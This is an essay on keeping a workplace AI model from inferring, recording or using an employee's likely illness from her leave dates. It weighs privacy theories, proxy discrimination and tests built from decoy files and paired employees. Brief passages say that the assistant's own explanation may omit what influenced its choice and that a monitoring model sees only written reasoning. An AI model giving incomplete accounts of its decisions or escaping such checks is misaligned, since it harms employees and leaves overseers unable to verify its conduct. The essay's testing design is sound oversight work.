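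A use rule might read: "If you suspect something about an employee's health, do not record it, pass it on or let it affect a plan." The company can read the assistant's notes and messages, but it also has to test the assistant's choices. It could invent two employees with the same skills and the same days off, already entered in their calendars for the next six months. One employee's calendar shows that the days off are for teaching at a college, and the other's gives no reason. If the assistant recommends the teacher much more often, a guess about the other employee's absences is probably affecting its choice. Messages are harder to check because they can contain hints, like the request for a hotel refrigerator.

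A company that follows a standard privacy checklist may have none of these tests. Landis and Kroll's *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework* (2024) compared a US guide for organisations' privacy programmes with the risks that inference creates, and found the guide's controls insufficient.

### Why an agent cannot simply avoid a conclusion

The knowledge rule has a difficulty of its own, which appears as soon as the assistant tries to follow it:

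1. The assistant reads that Dana is away every third Thursday.
2. It has to decide whether it may think about this any further.
3. To see the risk, it has to recognise that regular absences can be a sign of medical treatment.
4. Once it has recognised this, it has already made much of the inference that the rule forbids.

This is not quite a contradiction, because thinking about illness in general is different from believing that Dana is ill. The company could tell the assistant never to consider why anyone is away. The assistant could then drop the question before looking at any evidence, just as a person can leave a colleague's letter unopened without knowing what is in it.

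That works only when the assistant knows the subject of its reasoning in advance. It might be checking whether the fee for Dana's cancelled Lisbon trip went to the right budget. It finds a second fee, compares the dates with the leave table to rule out a duplicate, and sees the likely explanation. It learns that the subject is health only as it reaches the conclusion, so the rule can apply only afterwards.

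Stopping early can also reveal the secret. If the assistant abandons its analysis only for people who seem ill, the entry "absence analysis skipped for Dana" reveals as much as the refusal that exposed Bob's diagnosis. Deleting the conclusion doesn't help for long, because the assistant will probably reach it again the next time it reads the same files. A reminder not to think about Dana's absences would prevent this, but anyone who read it could guess the reason. The company can avoid these problems only by applying the same restriction to every employee.

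A second model could monitor the assistant's written reasoning and interrupt it, but it would have to recognise the forbidden conclusion, so the company would have moved the knowledge to another program. That may still be an improvement if the other program can't write plans or send messages. However, the second model can only monitor what the assistant writes down, and the model that identified Paris from scattered distances wrote out no reasoning.

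### Seeking a fact and arriving at it

A narrower instruction would be "Do not try to find out about anyone's health." The assistant would break this rule by trying to learn why Dana is away, even if it failed, but not by happening to infer the reason while checking a budget.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018) make a similar distinction for people in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. They imagine neighbours having a personal argument so loudly that you can't help hearing it. You haven't wronged them by noticing the argument, but you should not listen closely to find out what it is about. In another example, a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef and then serves a disappointing coq au vin. Anyone who tastes it can't help concluding that the story is false. On their view, a duty not to learn something lapses when it is impossible to fulfil, but a duty not to tell others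 can remain.

In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch proposes that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. He wants to explain how the US National Security Agency could violate people's rights by collecting their data, even though it never examined most of the data and so learned nothing about most of them. His account suggests that an assistant could wrong Dana by searching her records for signs of illness even if it found none, a case that a knowledge rule would miss.

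To enforce the instruction, the company needs evidence of what the assistant was trying to do. Several things could count:

- Unnecessary steps: the assistant opens parking records to choose a project leader. The company can take the records away and see whether its plans get worse.
- Attention to one person: it compares Dana's expense claims with her leave dates, but does this for nobody else.
- Revealing searches: after reading the leave table, it looks up treatments that patients receive every three weeks.
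- The request itself: a manager asks whether there is "anything I should know about Dana".

The company could also plant a decoy, such as a list of pharmacy refunds that is useless for staffing. Because some assistants open everything, the company would need a second useless file on a harmless subject, such as bicycle permits, for comparison. If the assistant opens the pharmacy list in 30 of 100 runs and the permit list in 28, it is probably opening files regardless of subject. If it opens the permit list in only two runs, it is probably looking for health information. The assistant's own explanation is weaker evidence because it may leave out what influenced the choice.

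An assistant can also have an ordinary business reason to investigate why Dana is away. A six-month project has about 130 working days, and Dana would miss about nine of them if her pattern continued. Whether it continues depends on its cause, so knowing the cause would help the assistant plan. The instruction has to forbid the investigation anyway. The assistant can instead ask Dana whether she is free on the dates that matter, without asking why she might not be.

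The instruction also doesn't cover what happens to a conclusion the assistant reaches by accident. Such a rule wouldn't have stopped the Lithuanian ethics commission from publishing partners' names either.

### Where an inference may go

A use rule has to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to do this. She holds that privacy norms also apply outside a separate private sphere. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, whether personal information flows appropriately depends on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the principles under which it passes between them.

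Dana gives her employer her leave dates so that it can pay her correctly and arrange cover. An assistant that tells a colleague "Dana is away on Thursday" stays within those purposes. If it tells her manager that she is probably having chemotherapy, it has inferred health information from the dates and disclosed it, without her agreement, to someone who makes decisions about her career. The theory doesn't rule out every use of health information. If Dana asks the assistant to move a meeting because of a hospital appointment, it can do so, but it shouldn't take the appointment into account when it chooses a project leader.

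It is less obvious how a theory about flows applies to an inference the assistant makes and keeps to itself. The May 2026 user study helps here because Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between generating an inference, keeping it and passing it on. Their software linked each conclusion about a participant to the messages behind it and scored it for confidence and sensitivity.

The software sorted the inferences into six categories, such as identity, relationships and goals. In each category, the participant chose one that stood out, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. Each participant rated 12 inferences, except for one who rated 11. They then explained their preferences in an interview and sketched who should have access to what.

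They were fairly comfortable overall, averaging 3.97 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise made a large difference to how comfortable they were.

| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest for both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

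Participants did not welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. They found 15 accurate inferences uncomfortable, along with 22 inaccurate ones. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family.

Monteiro and colleagues suggest different controls for each stage. When a system generates an inference, the user could see the evidence and accept or reject it. While the system keeps it, the user could correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Before the system passes it on, the user could approve each recipient and purpose.

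Dana's company could apply the last two stages fairly easily, by deleting the assistant's working notes once it has staffed the project and requiring her approval before anyone receives information about her health. The first stage is harder, because the assistant would have to write down its suspicion before Dana could reject it. The study also didn't cover employers, and it paired each recipient with a single use, such as advertisers with targeted advertising, so the ratings don't show whether participants objected more to the recipient or to the use.

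### When a proxy does the same work

The assistant could harm Dana in the same way without inferring anything about her health. It might find that people with regular days off tend to leave projects early, and rank her lower for that reason alone. A rule against using conclusions about health would not apply, because the assistant would have drawn none.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain when a neutral-looking fact is a proxy, or stand-in, for a forbidden one. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to come from affected families. If the software already had data on everyone's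 genetic risk, membership would probably add nothing to its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. Most of the people charged more would also be African American, but membership would probably predict claims just as well if the software already had data on everyone's race, so it is not a proxy for race.

The same test works for the leave pattern. The table shows the invented workforce of 1,000 again, on the assumption that half of ill project leaders and 5% of healthy ones leave early, whether or not they show the pattern.

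| Group | Employees | Of whom ill | Share who would leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the leave pattern | 59 | 10 | 12.6% |
| Does not show it | 941 | 10 | 5.5% |

The pattern seems to more than double the risk when the software has only leave dates. But it makes no difference to the risk among either ill or healthy employees. It is useful only because it helps identify those who are ill, so ranking Dana lower for it is proxy discrimination.

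It would be different if the project required someone to meet a client every Thursday. Dana would miss every third meeting whatever the reason for her leave, and a healthy colleague with the same absences would be equally unsuitable. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), where a company dismissed a man shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Court held that years of service are not the same as age, although the two are correlated. It added that the case would be different if an employer singled out people with a certain pension status because the employer assumed they were older.

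Prince and Schwarcz argue that banning the obvious proxies doesn't solve the problem. An American law on genetic discrimination stops employers and health insurers from using test results, family medical history or visits to a genetic counsellor. Software that lacks these facts can instead use membership of an online group, or a combination of shopping, browsing and location data that nobody would recognise as genetic. They think this substitution is practically inevitable when a forbidden trait predicts the outcome and no permitted data measure the same thing more directly. They base this on how such software works, not on a measured rate, but the anonymised texts that still revealed their authors offer some support.

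One of Prince and Schwarcz's remedies is to reverse the usual rule and forbid every factor that regulators have not approved. US health insurers covered by the Affordable Care Act, for example, may set prices using only the number of people insured, their area, their age and whether they smoke. Prince and Schwarcz accept that such a short list leaves AI with almost no advantage over older statistical methods. That is a serious loss for an insurer trying to predict claims, but perhaps a smaller one for a company choosing among a few project leaders it already knows.

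Another remedy is to collect data on the forbidden trait to test for proxies. The comparison in the table is impossible unless someone knows who is ill, so a company that hides health data from everyone can't find out whether its assistant discriminates. The company could give the data to an auditor who has no part in staffing decisions.

### Whether an inference alone can wrong someone

This does not settle whether the assistant wrongs Dana merely by working out that she is probably ill. A similar question arose in 2014, when the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that searched public Twitter posts for signs of distress and alerted any of the writer's followers who had signed up. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity closed the app after nine days.

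The charity's position resembles the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's, whose 1975 article "The Right to Privacy" is the usual starting point for this debate. She thought the right to privacy was a cluster of other rights, such as rights over one's property. Course notes from Pomona College divide these into rights that limit how others may acquire information and rights that limit how they may use it. If you own a picture, for example, you have a right that others not look at it. But Thomson thought you waive this right if you leave the picture where a visitor would find it hard to avoid seeing it, even by mistake.

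Thomson didn't discuss inference directly in these examples, but Rumbold and Wilson argue that her reasoning extends to it, so that anyone who may look at your school photograph may also work out which school you went to. The principle is that people may reason freely from facts they legitimately hold. Thomson was similarly permissive about gossip. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, she argues that acquaintances don't violate your rights by sharing personal information about you if they learned it without violating your rights and break no confidence by sharing it.

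Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident. They imagine Annabel, a famous actress who publishes her DNA to support medical research, without realising that it shows she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher called Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. They argue that Brian violates her right to privacy because she didn't choose to publish her diagnosis. They accept the surprising consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party, he would infringe her right by making "any effort to deduce" her condition from her stories, even if he never told anyone.

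This seems to condemn a lot of ordinary thinking, but they limit the duty in two ways. First, it covers only facts that the reasoner has grounds to think are private and that the person would want to keep private, so Brian may publish Annabel's eye colour. Second, other considerations can outweigh the right. Someone who deduces that their sister has lost her job may tell the family if this will help them support her.

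Their case depends heavily on intuitions about what it means to waive a right. Lauritz Munch gives a different argument in his work on statistical evidence. Suppose one stranger X-rays your locked safe, and another uses software to predict its contents from public information about you. Munch argues that the two need not differ morally if they are about equally reliable, though many people would object only to the X-ray.

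Thomson's argument for the freedom to reason is most persuasive when an inference arises during necessary work. The assistant has to look at calendars, and it can't know in advance what each comparison will reveal. But the argument is weaker for Dana than for someone who posts on Twitter, because Dana gave her leave dates to her employer, probably in confidence, and the employer has a duty not to pass on what it learns from them.

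Rumbold and Wilson's argument is strongest against deliberate deduction by someone who knows the fact is private. This applies to the assistant because the company has told it to stay out of the medical folder. Munch's comparison is most convincing when a prediction is nearly as reliable as the file. A 62% guess is much less reliable than a doctor's letter, so it doesn't yet support treating the two alike, though a few more clues could change that. On all of these views, the assistant would be wrong to tell Dana's manager if the company holds her leave dates in confidence. They disagree mainly about conclusions the assistant reaches but doesn't share, which are also the hardest for the company to check.

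### A combined wording

The company could combine the parts of these rules that it can test:

1. Do not open the medical folder or anything made from it.
2. Choose project leaders only by their skills, experience, stated preferences and number of available working days. Do not open other records for this purpose.
3. Do not try to find out why anyone is away. If a project depends on particular dates, ask the employee whether they are free.
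4. If you come to suspect something about anyone's health, do not record it, mention it, hint at it or rely on it.
5. If an employee tells you about their health for a particular purpose, use the information only for that purpose.

The second instruction prevents most of the trouble because it removes the clues instead of telling the assistant to ignore them. A separate program could count each person's available days before the assistant sees anything, much as the first team in a clean room passes on only a description. The assistant would learn that Dana is available on 121 of 130 days, almost the same as a colleague with a two-week holiday. It would not see that her nine days off are Thursdays three weeks apart, or whether she has cancelled any trips.

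The company would have to accept somewhat worse forecasts. The assistant might recommend Dana without warning anyone that she may have to step down, and the project might suffer as a result.

Several inferences remain possible. The assistant still sees individual dates when it arranges meetings, and may suspect from them that Dana is ill. The company can test whether such suspicions usually affect the assistant's choices, but it can't prove that they never do. Dana's manager can read the same leave table and draw his own conclusion, since these instructions apply only to the assistant. The fourth instruction covers only health, so the assistant could still record a guess that Dana is looking for another job, or infer an employee's religion from the holidays they take.

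It may also conclude that someone with many absences is less available. An employee who needs treatment every week would have about 104 available days and would rank below Dana, even though the assistant had not guessed about either person's health. A day of treatment counts the same as any other day off, so the count is not a proxy for illness, but it still puts people who need frequent treatment at a disadvantage. The company would need a separate rule to make allowances for them, and someone would have to know who they are to apply it.
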